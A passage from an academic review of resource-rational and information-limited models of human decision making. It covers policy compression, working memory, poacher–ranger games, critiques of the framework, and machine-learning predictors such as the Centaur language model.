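The model also changes the role of $\beta$ in the noisy-optimal rule. Ilut and Valchev assume that people randomise to learn, and that they randomise more when they are less certain. People's choices then follow the softmax formula with a $\beta$ that rises as they learn, whereas modellers normally fit a constant $\beta$. Choices should therefore look noisiest in unfamiliar situations. But the model depends heavily on assuming that uncertainty is unpleasant in itself and that people experiment in proportion to it. Ilut and Valchev don't derive either assumption from the improvement in decisions that Good and Russell had in mind.

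### Working out what a thought is worth

These explanations face a regress objection, because calculating the value of a computation itself takes computation. In the first spider experiment, the web had only 17 circles, but the decision process over beliefs had more than four billion possible states, so nobody solves it before the first click. Evolution or learning may supply good ways of thinking, but people still need some method they can apply as they go with little computation.

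Russell and Wefald proposed to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting, as the formula for the driver does. This can make a person stop too early. If she has drawn one sample in favour of A, she gains nothing from just one more, because it will either agree or produce a tie. She therefore stops and earns 57% of the prize when a sample costs 0.01, although five samples would earn her 58.5%. At least two recent models of human planning use this shortcut. In the spider experiments, however, it generally earned less than the optimal policy and predicted people's clicks poorly.

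Lieder, Tom Griffiths and others have suggested that an agent can estimate the value of a computation that may lead to others by taking a weighted average of simpler quantities, such as its value as the last step and the value of knowing everything. The true value usually lies between these two. In the sampling example, one more sample adds nothing to accuracy and unlimited samples add 12 percentage points. The agent can learn the weights from experience, which is much easier than solving the full decision process.

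Simple rules need even less. In the first spider experiment, a person can keep extending the best route and stop when it is far enough ahead of the next best. She only has to compare the leading routes, and her results are close to optimal. This rule fits the behaviour of many participants. However, they responded less to the size of the lead than the optimal model does, and they gave too much weight, relative to that lead, to how good the best route was in itself. Someone who stops at a route that is good enough, without checking how close the others are, would show the same tendency.

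Such a rule suits only some environments, and people in the second experiment used different search orders in different environments. They had seen examples of the possible rewards and played practice rounds, so they could have learned which order worked. Psychologists don't yet understand how people learn this so quickly when there are so many possible strategies. If people rely on learned rules, they should plan well after practice and make characteristic mistakes when conditions change. For example, a person who has learned to drop routes that begin with a large loss will at first keep dropping them where the largest gains come after losses.

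## How can limited information capacity explain what people do?

A cashier who knows the codes for forty kinds of fruit and vegetable only has to see what is on the scale and recall its code. In a rush, she may enter the code for bananas by mistake because she enters it more often than any other. Another kind of model explains this mistake by a limit on how much information about the situation she can use when choosing an action. The effort of thinking step by step doesn't explain it, because she isn't planning anything.

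### Measuring policy complexity

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and a commuter takes her umbrella exactly when it rains. Anyone who sees her leave home learns whether it is raining, so her choice carries one bit about the weather. If she takes the umbrella every day, her choice carries zero bits. If she chooses correctly on 90% of wet mornings and 90% of dry ones, it carries 0.53 bits.

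Policy complexity is the average amount of information that an agent's actions carry about its situation. The general formula, known as mutual information, is

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}.$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance of action $a$ in that situation, and $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes $a$ overall. If the situation makes no difference to what the agent does, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the policy's complexity is zero. The measure does not include how hard the policy was to find. If a commuter studies ten years of weather records and decides always to take an umbrella, her policy still has zero complexity.

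A limited agent maximises its average reward minus a price $\kappa$ for each bit:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) \; - \; \kappa\, I(S;A).$$

At the best policy, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. In each situation, all the actions it uses must therefore have the same value of $Q(s,a) - \kappa \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$. Solving this for the policy gives

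$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto P^*(a)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}.$$

The probability that an agent takes an action in a given situation is proportional to how often it takes that action overall, times the same exponential factor as in the noisy-optimal rule. The overall frequencies also depend on these probabilities, so a modeller starts with a guess and recalculates each from the other until they are consistent.

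The economist Christopher Sims brought this kind of limit into economics in 2003 with his work on rational inattention. He argued that if people can take in only so many bits, they will respond to economic news slowly and inexactly, even when it is freely available. In a related theory by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, an agent starts with default probabilities for its actions and is penalised for departing from them. The noisy-optimal rule is the case where all the defaults are equal. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, credit Naftali Tishby and his collaborators with the version above, which they call policy compression. In that version, the default probability of each action is how often the agent takes it overall. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, stress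 this difference because it leads agents to favour actions they already take often.

### Why frequent actions attract errors

Suppose a worker at a recycling plant sees bottles, jars and cans equally often. Bottles and jars belong in bin A and cans in bin B, and each correct choice earns a reward of 1. Each bit of information she uses about an item subtracts 0.63 from her reward, which makes the exponential factor for one unit of reward equal to 3.

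If she uses bin A for five objects in six, her odds of choosing A are 5 to 1 before she looks. For a bottle or a jar, the factor of 3 raises them to 15 to 1, or 93.75%. For a can, it lowers them to 5 to 3, or 62.5%. The average over the three kinds of object is 83%, which matches the five in six we assumed, so this is the best limited policy. The table compares it with three others.

| Policy | A for bottles and jars | A for cans | A overall | Average reward | Bits | Reward minus cost of bits |
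|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 67% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Always A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Noisy-optimal, same factor of 3 | 75% | 25% | 58% | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Best limited policy | 93.75% | 62.5% | 83% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The best limited policy puts most cans in the wrong bin. The worker chooses A 83% of the time, although A is right for only 67% of objects. The noisy-optimal rule earns the same reward but uses more information. Because every mistake loses 1, this rule missorts the same share of cans as bottles, whatever the value of $\beta$, so it can't produce a bias towards the frequent action. If the penalty for each bit of information is 1 or more, the best policy is to put everything in bin A.

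Policy compression also avoids the noisy-optimal rule's problem with duplicate options, as the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed for rational inattention in 2015. If the plant adds a second bin for cans, the two bins split B's overall frequency, and the chance of choosing A stays the same.

### Looking for the bias in three tasks

Lai and Gershman designed three tasks to test for this bias. In each, the same 200 people saw one of three pictures at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was most likely to earn a point. Every task had two conditions.

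In the first task, all pictures appeared equally often in one condition. In the other, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the rest, so its key was correct most often. When shown either of the two rarer pictures, people pressed this frequent key more than the other wrong key. They showed no such preference when all pictures were equally common. The effect was small (0.25 standard deviations for one rare picture and 0.15 for the other). The noisy-optimal rule instead predicts that people will press both wrong keys equally often, because the two were equally unlikely to be rewarded.

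In the second task, one condition had a separate correct key for each picture. In the other, a single key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. For those two, people favoured the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation, although both keys always earned points. They also earned more points than in the first condition, with slightly simpler policies. But they compressed their policies far less than they could have. Average complexity fell by only 0.2 standard deviations, although pressing the shared key every time would have earned every point with a complexity of zero.

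In the third task, as in the recycling plant, one key was correct for two pictures and another for the third. People had two seconds to answer in one condition and one second in the other. With less time, policy complexity and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation or more. People pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, but they didn't press the third picture's key more often for the other two. Carelessness alone should have increased both mistakes.

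Policy compression fitted people's choices and response times better than a standard learner with the noisy-optimal rule, and better than a model combining such a learner with a working memory of limited size. Several of the five versions of the compression model fitted almost equally well, so Lai and Gershman chose the one whose simulated learning most resembled people's. That version adjusts $\beta$ during learning according to both a capacity limit and a level of reward that the person aims for, much as in satisficing.

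However, neither rival included a general habit of repeating frequently pressed keys, which could produce at least part of the bias without any limit on information. Policy compression explains why this habit would be useful to someone with such a limit. In the first two tasks, people with simple policies did earn more reward the more they favoured the frequent key. But most people earned less than the best possible reward for the number of bits they used, so they must have made other kinds of error.

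Each person's policy complexity was also fairly similar from task to task, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. This might reflect a fixed personal capacity or how much effort each person was willing to make for the money.

### Why more pictures are harder to learn

In 2012, Anne Collins and Michael Frank published an experiment that has become a standard test for such theories. *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Fang and Sims, 2021) describes the design. (Chris Sims is a cognitive scientist, not the economist of the same name.) The 78 participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. They learned more slowly in blocks with more pictures, even when they had seen each picture as many times as in smaller blocks. A standard reinforcement learner doesn't show this set-size effect, because it stores a separate value for each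 picture and key, so practice with one picture doesn't interfere with another.

Collins and Frank explained the effect by combining slow reinforcement learning with a fast but fragile working memory. The memory stores the result of a single trial perfectly, then gradually loses it. Suppose each trial removes a tenth of what remains. In a block of two pictures, a picture returns after about two trials on average, when 81% is left. In a block of six, it returns after about six trials, when 53% is left. The memory can also hold only a few items, so people rely on it less in blocks with more pictures. If it can hold three pictures, it contributes half as much in a block of six as in a block of three.

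A larger block doesn't require more information when measured as policy complexity, so this measure doesn't explain why people would simplify their policy in larger blocks. Three pictures with three different keys require $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Six pictures require the same 1.58 bits if each key is correct for two of them, because there are still only three keys to choose from. Fang and Sims fitted a model with a single penalty per bit to Collins and Frank's data, and it did not reproduce the set-size effect. People's estimated policy complexity also fell as the blocks grew, whereas a fixed capacity should have kept it level.

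Fang and Sims therefore add a second cost, for the information that a person's internal representation carries about the picture. Telling six pictures apart requires 2.58 bits, and telling three apart requires 1.58, so this cost does grow with the number of pictures. With both costs, the model reproduces the effect. The sum of squared errors between simulated and human learning curves fell from 0.256 with policy complexity alone to 0.078 with both costs.

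Most of that improvement arises because the models with both costs also allow a different $\beta$ for each number of pictures. A model with policy complexity alone and the same freedom had an error of 0.083, which is almost as good. The second cost offers a reason why $\beta$ should change with the number of pictures, which policy complexity alone doesn't, but the data give little basis for choosing between the models. Fang and Sims also didn't compare their models with the one based on working memory. A conference abstract, *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning*, reports that a model with policy complexity fitted the same data about as well as Collins and Frank's models did. The model could fit this well even if it doesn't predict the set-size effect from a fixed limit.

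Delay is a better test, because forgetting depends on how long ago a person last saw a picture and policy complexity doesn't. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the task separates working memory from slow learning because only working memory suffers when more trials come between two appearances of a picture. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* (2026) found that delay affected accuracy, and attributes the slower improvement in larger blocks to limited capacity and decay.

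So forgetting probably explains the set-size effect better, but the working-memory model cannot produce the bias towards frequent keys. Forgetting and limited information capacity may well operate together. In another dataset of 40 people, Lai and Gershman found the bias at every block size. It seemed to grow slightly, though not steadily, with the number of pictures, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

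### When there are too many actions to consider

Three keys are easy to keep in mind, but someone deciding what to cook has hundreds of options. Liu and Gershman suggest that people first narrow these down to a few and then decide how closely to match them to the situation. In earlier experiments, people mostly thought of options that were good in general, even when those options suited the situation badly.

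In simulations of a task with 16 situations and 32 actions, Liu and Gershman compared this habit with picking actions at random. Choosing from generally good actions worked better when the agent considered few actions and had a simple policy. An agent whose policy has zero complexity does the same thing in every situation, so it needs the action with the highest average value. The advantage disappeared for agents with complex policies, which can use actions that are excellent in one situation and poor in the rest. It also disappeared when the agents used a statistical method that corrects for having sampled some actions more than others, so the habit's usefulness depends on how the agent then chooses among the sampled actions.

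The researchers then tested 75 people with six pictures and seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 for one picture and lost 0.18 for each of the other five. The seventh, a safe key, always earned 0.2. Pressing one of the other six at random earns only 0.017 on average, so a person who ignores the pictures should press the safe key. A perfect policy earns 1 but requires 2.58 bits. Someone who learns the keys for three pictures and presses the safe key for the others earns 0.6 on average, using 1.79 bits and only four keys.

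People had to answer within 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. With shorter deadlines, they had simpler policies, used fewer different keys, pressed the safe key more often and earned less, all as the theory predicts. People who used more keys also tended to have more complex policies, with a correlation of 0.67. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a policy that uses only two keys can't have more than one bit of complexity.

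But 13 of the 75 people earned well below the 0.2 they could have earned by always pressing the safe key. They used six or seven keys without matching them to the pictures. A limit on policy complexity can't explain this, because always pressing the safe key requires no information. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had only a vague idea of what each key was worth, and adding noise to the values in a simulation produced similar failures. The main results held without these people.

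### Why unusual actions take longer

Policy complexity also leads to predictions about response times. An efficient code gives short messages to common items and long messages to rare ones. If the brain stores actions in a similar code and reads it at a constant speed, people should take longer to select actions that are unusual for them. The number of bits needed to pick action $a$ in situation $s$ is $\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$. For the worker at the recycling plant, putting a bottle in bin A takes $\log_2(0.9375/0.8333) = 0.17$ bits, while putting a can in bin B takes $\log_2(0.375/0.1667) = 1.17$ bits. She should therefore take longer to sort a can correctly than a bottle.

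Lai and Gershman included policy complexity in their model, along with a measure of how undecided the person is between actions. In all three of their tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.67. The two rival models predicted the opposite. In the experiment with seven keys, responses took about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra bit of policy complexity. The number of keys people used had at most a weak effect of its own, which disappeared when keys were counted slightly differently. Policy complexity may explain why people respond more slowly when they have more alternatives, as the psychologist William Hick found in 1952.

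In these tasks, a key press has no effect on which picture comes next. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, September 2026) extended the theory to tasks in which actions have later consequences. Its learner uses SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the learner takes next instead of the best one. The learner also tracks how often it takes each action. Before each update, it subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty is larger the more its action depended on the present situation.

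The predicted response time in situation $s$ is

$$RT(s) = RT_0 + m \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)},$$

where $RT_0$ is the time needed for the movement itself and $m$ is the time per unit of information. This is an average over all the actions the learner might take in that situation. For the recycling worker the sum is 0.18 bits for a can and 0.07 for a bottle or jar, so a can should take about two and a half times as much decision time.

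Wu and Sims tested the learner in two simulated grids, one where it had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole and one where it had to walk along a cliff. When the learner was penalised more heavily for using information, it used simpler policies, earned less and became faster. It still slowed down near the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a routine move could be disastrous.

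The learner also faced a series of 20 different layouts. When the penalty for using information was small, it adapted closely to each layout and did much worse when the layout changed. A large penalty reduced the loss at each change, but the learner never did as well on any layout. A simple policy may therefore have some value in a changing world beyond saving effort.

Nobody has yet compared these predictions with human behaviour. Wu and Sims used only simulations, with arbitrary values for $RT_0$ and $m$. They left it to future work to check whether the cost in each situation predicts how long people take to respond.

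### A limit on the length of the algorithm

A simple rule can produce a complex policy. "Repeat whatever was rewarded last time" takes few bits to write down, but it makes a person's actions depend heavily on the situation. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the length of the learning algorithm itself. They train a neural network on many problems until it works as a learning algorithm that uses the results so far to choose what to try next. The training maximises reward subject to a limit on the number of bits needed to store the network's connections.

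They applied this to an experiment by Samuel Gershman in which 44 people played 20 games with two slot machines, choosing ten times in each game. An ideal player would weigh what each try could reveal, as in the example of the new lunch place. Networks up to about 144 bits long explored with a lot of randomness, following something like the noisy-optimal rule. Longer ones increasingly used Thompson sampling. A player using this method draws a possible value for each machine from her beliefs and picks the machine with the higher draw, which is close to what the single-draw travellers did in the airline experiment. From about 1,440 bits, the networks also gave a small bonus to the machine they knew less about.

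This family of networks described 32 of the 44 people better than any other model. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, was 5,563, against 6,159 for a mixture of the known strategies (lower is better). A single limit, set separately for each person, covers a range of strategies that researchers usually treat as separate theories, so the networks may fit better partly because they can capture differences between people.

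Experimenters can't shorten a person's learning algorithm, so Binz and Schulz looked at people whose mental resources probably differ. In a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task, two options pay 100 each time but lose 25 on average once penalties are included. The other two pay 50 and gain 25 on average. Healthy people gradually move to the second pair, but patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep choosing the first. Networks with short descriptions made the same mistake. Networks with longer descriptions also matched a change during adolescence, when people begin to explore uncertain options more deliberately but not more randomly.

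These comparisons are suggestive at best. Brain damage changes many things besides the length of an algorithm, such as how people respond to losses, and nobody has measured how many bits a patient has lost.

### A limit on memory in a poaching game

The last limit is on how much an agent can remember. Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, study a game between a poacher and a ranger. Each picks one of several sites in every round. The poacher loses 1 if they meet. Otherwise he gains 1 if there is a rhino at his site and nothing if there isn't. Both players know how likely a rhino is at each site.

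Suppose there are four sites, with rhino probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In equilibrium, the ranger guards the richer sites more, so that all four give the poacher the same expected payoff, about 0.10 per round. The poacher goes to the poorest site 31% of the time and to the richest only 20%. Most people find it more natural to match the probabilities, going to the four sites 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time.

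Liu and Halpern model each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. The poacher remembers roughly where the ranger went in the last $M$ rounds, but not in what order, and goes to the site with the highest expected reward given those memories. Once the memory is full, each new observation replaces a random old one. With four sites, a memory that holds up to ten observations has 1,001 possible states, and one that holds up to a hundred has about 4.6 million.

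With $M = 1{,}000$, both players come close to the equilibrium. With $M = 10$, the poacher comes much closer to matching the probabilities, even though he still picks what looks like the best site in every round. This is because a small memory gives him a poor estimate of where the ranger goes. If he underestimates her visits to the poorest and the richest site by 10 percentage points each, the poorest looks 0.12 better than it is and the richest 0.18 better, because an unguarded site is worth more if it has more rhinos. Errors of the same size therefore tend to send him to the rich sites.

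People also tend to react strongly to bad events, and Liu and Halpern found that this can help them. A poacher with a large memory earned 0.098 per round when he counted every observation once. He earned 0.165 when he counted each capture twice, and 0.205, about double the equilibrium payoff, when he counted it five times. This worked because the ranger predictably returned to the site that had looked best so far, so a poacher who quickly left the place where he was caught avoided her. Against a ranger who chose sites with fixed probabilities, all the poacher's strategies did about equally well.

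In the experiment, 94 people played the poacher in two games of 100 rounds each, against a simulated ranger who remembered 100 observations. Liu and Halpern divided them into three groups by which sites they visited in the last 25 rounds. The first group stuck to one site or visited all of them equally, perhaps to finish quickly. The second visited sites in proportion to the rhino probabilities, and an automaton that had two memories and counted captures twice reproduced their visits best. The third seemed to expect the ranger to match the probabilities and responded as level-2 players would. An automaton with ten memories and no extra weight on captures came closest to their visits.

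The automata were much worse at predicting what people did from one round to the next. After catching a rhino, people went back to the same site 49% of the time, while the automata did so 87% to 92% of the time. After a round without a rhino or a capture, the figures were 38% for people and 74% to 85% for the automata. People returned least often after being caught, as the theory predicts, but they also kept moving when they had no apparent reason to leave. They may have been trying to stay unpredictable, which an automaton doesn't do if it always goes to the site that looks best.

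## Do models with resource limits predict people better than their rivals?

Many of the models in the last two sections fit people's choices well, but often only after researchers had picked the penalty for thinking, or for each bit of information, that gave the best fit. A critic can reasonably ask whether the limits explain the behaviour or the researchers just found a penalty that matches it.

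### Can any behaviour be optimal under some cost?

The shopper with two phone contracts saves 60 if she picks the better one. She can toss a coin, which takes no time and gains her 30 on average. She can compare the monthly prices for one minute, which gains her 48, or work everything out in twenty minutes, which gains her 60. If a minute of her time is worth less than 0.63, working everything out is best. If it is worth more than 18, she should toss a coin, and in between she should compare the prices. A modeller can therefore make any of the three methods optimal by choosing a suitable value for her time.

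With a single price per minute, the model still rules out some behaviour, since no price makes it optimal to spend twenty minutes on the calculation and then sign the worse contract. But a modeller who can give every mental procedure its own cost can explain even that, by setting that procedure's cost to zero and every other procedure's cost above 60. The claim that people are optimal given their limits then fits any behaviour, as does the claim that they are optimal for some reward function.

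Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article make versions of this objection. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the limit changes with the topic. It is time in models of decisions, storage in models of memory, and the number of variables in models of reasoning. They would use the same kind of limit in every model, a limit on the amount of information a person can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that this works for limits on what people can represent, but not for limits on how much computation they can do with those representations.

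Different limits can also lead to the same bias. People often judge the chance of two events both happening to be higher than the chance of one of them, which is impossible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of rain this week and a 20% chance of a train strike. The chance of both is at most 20%, but if she averages the two numbers she gets 55%. Averaging may be a sensible way to cope with noisy estimates. But a person who imagines only a few possible weeks, because imagining each one takes time, can also end up with biased probabilities. Adam Sanborn and colleagues point out that explanations like these probably can't all be true, even though each has a resource-rational justification. Deciding between them requires experiments for which they make different predictions.

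Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers to derive the best procedure under some assumed limits, compare it with the data, and revise the assumptions if the fit is poor. Dobromir Rahnev warns that in most experiments it isn't hard to find assumptions under which people look nearly rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them. A good fit doesn't show whether they are deciding perfectly with a distorted idea of the probabilities or deciding badly with a less distorted one.

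Psychologists had already argued in much the same way about Bayesian models of the mind. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected that many of these models paid too little attention to mental processes. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called them "just-so stories", because modellers can change their assumptions about people's beliefs and goals after seeing the data. Griffiths and others replied that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that researchers should judge it against specific alternatives.

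Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, also defend resource rationality as an advance in method. They agree with Rahnev that its successes can't prove that people are resource-rational, and they see an important future task in finding a principled way to identify people's limits. They suggest that, in the meantime, researchers can assume people are optimal and use this assumption to infer the limits. This seems to me a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but a limit inferred by assuming optimality can't serve as evidence that people are optimal.

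One of the exchanges shows that a model's predictions can depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which people lifted a box of 250 grams, then lifted it together with two boxes of 30 grams each. People said that the single box felt heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density, partly from prior expectations, and multiply the two. If people expect a volume of two boxes, shift their estimate halfway towards it, and judge density accurately in grams per box, the single box feels like $1.5 \times 250 = 375$ grams and the three boxes like $2.5 \times 103 = 258$. But if they also shift their density estimate halfway towards an expected 200 grams per box, the results are 338 and 379, and the model no longer predicts the illusion. The explanation therefore needs separate evidence of how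 uncertain people are about volume and density.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that people make large and foreseeable mistakes, such as driving drunk or risking their lives for a selfie. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a way of thinking has to be judged by its average results over all the situations a person might face, so a few bad decisions don't refute the theory. Davis and Marcus also point out that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths reply that human memory may suit the problems our ancestors faced better than modern ones. Both replies are consistent with the theory, but the second lets the modeller choose the environment as well as how heavily the model penalises thinking.

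### Fixing the costs in advance

Some experiments build a trade-off between speed and accuracy into their rules. People watch a cloud of moving dots, say whether most of them are moving left or right, and earn a point for each correct answer. They can look at each cloud for as long as they like, but looking longer leaves less time for the others. Suppose half a second of looking gives 80% correct answers and a full second gives 90%, with a one-second pause after each answer. Looking for half a second earns $0.8/1.5 = 0.53$ points per second, while looking for a full second earns $0.9/2 = 0.45$.

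In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues derived the best point at which to stop looking in tasks like this. Lieder and Griffiths report that people look for longer than this. The model makes a definite prediction once the trade-off between time and accuracy is fixed, and people deviate from it in a surprising direction, since psychologists have more often accused people of deciding too quickly. A modeller could still treat people as optimal by assuming that they dislike mistakes more than the lost points justify, but would then need other evidence of that dislike.

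When the rules don't fix the limit, researchers can try to measure it separately. In the experiment with the ridges, they measured the errors of sight and touch before predicting how people would combine the two senses. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes describe a similar approach to thought and action, which they published with Alonso Vera in 2009. They first calibrated the limits with independent data, then calculated which strategy would work best under those limits, and only then compared it with what people did.

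Researchers can also test whether a resource limit causes poor performance by making the task less demanding. Children younger than about 8 to 12 are often much worse than adults at combining several sources of uncertain information. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds combined what they saw with what they had learned as well as adults did when the task was simple enough. This suggests that children this young can do this kind of reasoning but lack the resources for harder tasks.

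Predictions also depend on the form of the limit. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford distinguish a fixed capacity from a cost that rises as people use more of a resource. The worker at the recycling plant puts 62.5% of cans in the wrong bin when each correct choice earns her 1 and each bit of information costs her 0.63. If correct choices earn 2 instead, using more information becomes worthwhile, and she should misplace only 21% of cans. A worker with a fixed capacity of the same number of bits would still misplace 62.5%. An experimenter could therefore tell the two kinds of limit apart by changing the payment.

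It is harder to apply a resource limit estimated in one task to another. Lai and Gershman's participants had fairly similar policy complexity in all three tasks, but with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57, a person's complexity in one task accounts for only about 18% to 32% of the variation in another. Some of the remaining variation will be measurement error. A stricter test would estimate how much reward each person gives up to reduce policy complexity by one bit in one task, then use that estimate, without adjustment, to predict their choices in the next.

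Models with resource limits most clearly outperform their rivals in predicting how long people take to decide. A model of an optimal agent that thinks instantly cannot explain why some decisions take longer than others. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, policy compression correctly predicted who would be slower, while its rivals predicted the opposite. The model of four-in-a-row players also had some success in predicting response times, although the researchers had fitted it only to moves.

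### Ten thousand choices between gambles

Researchers usually design such experiments to bring out the effect of a particular limit, so a model can do well in them and still predict choices in general poorly. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested theories on a much broader set of problems. They asked people to choose between two gambles in each of 9,831 problems, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset, and paid each person according to one randomly chosen answer.

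Expected utility theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, also lets people distort the probabilities:

$$V_{\text{EU}} = \sum_i u(x_i)\, p_i \qquad\qquad V_{\text{PT}} = \sum_i u(x_i)\, w(p_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an outcome, $p_i$ is its probability, $u$ is how much a person values an outcome and $w$ is how much weight she gives a probability. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount should prefer 6 for certain to a 5% chance of 100, which is worth 5. If she treats a 5% chance as 10%, the gamble seems worth 10 and she takes it. For both theories, Peterson and colleagues used the noisy-optimal rule to turn values into choices.

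Economists and psychologists have proposed many formulas for $u$ and $w$. Peterson and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find the curves that best predicted people's choices, which let them test each theory in its best possible form. They also trained an unconstrained network, which could combine all the information about both gambles in any way. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the gamble most people chose, in problems it had not trained on. The last column compares each model's improvement over chance (50%) with the unconstrained network's improvement.

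| Model | Correct predictions | Share of the network's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, best curve | 81.41% | 90% |
| Prospect theory, best curves | 82.33% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 98% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | 100% |

Expected utility with random errors, which is the noisy-optimal rule with a flexible reward function, therefore does remarkably well. But the measure is fairly loose, since a model that predicts 55% counts as correct when 95% of people choose a gamble. Peterson and colleagues' main measure, also used in earlier comparisons of such models, is how far the predicted percentages are from the real ones.

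The largest improvement came from allowing the value of a gamble to depend on the other gamble on offer. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows this, whatever curves they use. The researchers compared the classic theories' predictions with the network's to find out where the theories fail. The predictions differed most when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when people had to choose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

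The researchers then built the mixture of theories to deal with these cases. It has two curves for outcomes, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two curves for probabilities, one that leaves them unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve contributes, based mainly on features such as the largest and smallest outcomes. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model bypasses the curves and networks and predicts that a fixed percentage of people will choose the worse one.

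The mixture predicts almost as well as the unconstrained network, and a psychologist can understand it. But it doesn't explain why people would switch between these curves. Limited computation is a possible reason, since an agent that can't calculate values exactly can choose better by comparing the options with each other, as in the experiments with decoys. Peterson and colleagues didn't derive their mixture from any such limit, and they leave future researchers to work out what process produces these choices and whether it makes sense.

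Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 existing theories, some of which include effects of context, and none of them beat prospect theory on the full dataset. Another model, BEAST, did better. It combines the average value of each gamble with the results of four kinds of mental simulation, so it resembles the models in which people decide from a few samples, although it doesn't calculate how many samples would be best. BEAST predicted best when there was little data, but the network overtook it as the dataset grew. In general, theories devised by people did better on datasets of the size that psychologists used to have. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept theories too simple.

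### Estimating how much is left to explain

A researcher needs a flexible network for comparison to know whether 82% is a good result, because some choices can't be predicted from the gambles alone. If 70% of people choose the first gamble in a problem, a model that knows nothing about the individual can predict at most 70% of their choices correctly. An accurate network gives an estimate of how much of people's behaviour is systematic, and a theory that predicts less accurately is missing something that a better theory could explain. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed measuring a theory's completeness this way, as its share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess.

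The network's result is only a lower bound on how well people can be predicted, because a better network or more data might reveal further patterns. The result also depends on the network's input. Maia-3, for example, predicted chess moves better when its input included the previous positions as well as the current one, so a researcher who had tested only networks without the previous positions would have underestimated how predictable people are.

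There seems to be more left to explain in games. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions by people playing over 2,400 two-player games for the first time. A neural network again predicted their choices better than the leading theories. The researchers used it to develop a simpler model in which people's ability to find the best response, and to reason about the other player, depends on how complex the game is. We would expect this if computation is limited, but many theories besides resource rationality would also predict that people do worse in complicated games.

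### A language model trained on psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment with a single model. They further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out in words, with over 10 million responses by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, reads an experiment's instructions and a person's choices so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

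Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than cognitive models designed for the individual tasks. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some kinds of task it had not trained on. This is a harder test than most cognitive models face, because a typical model of learning from rewards, for example, can't be applied to a logic puzzle. But the specialised models have only a few adjustable numbers each, while Centaur has 70 billion and had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

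Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than imitating the person from start to finish. Suppose someone playing two slot machines stays with the same machine 90% of the time. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" is right 90% of the time, but a simulated player who followed it would never try the other machine. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur both ways against the original Llama models and models designed for each task. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but the behaviour it generated itself differed systematically from theirs. Researchers who hope to try out experiments on simulated participants need a model that can generate humanlike behaviour.

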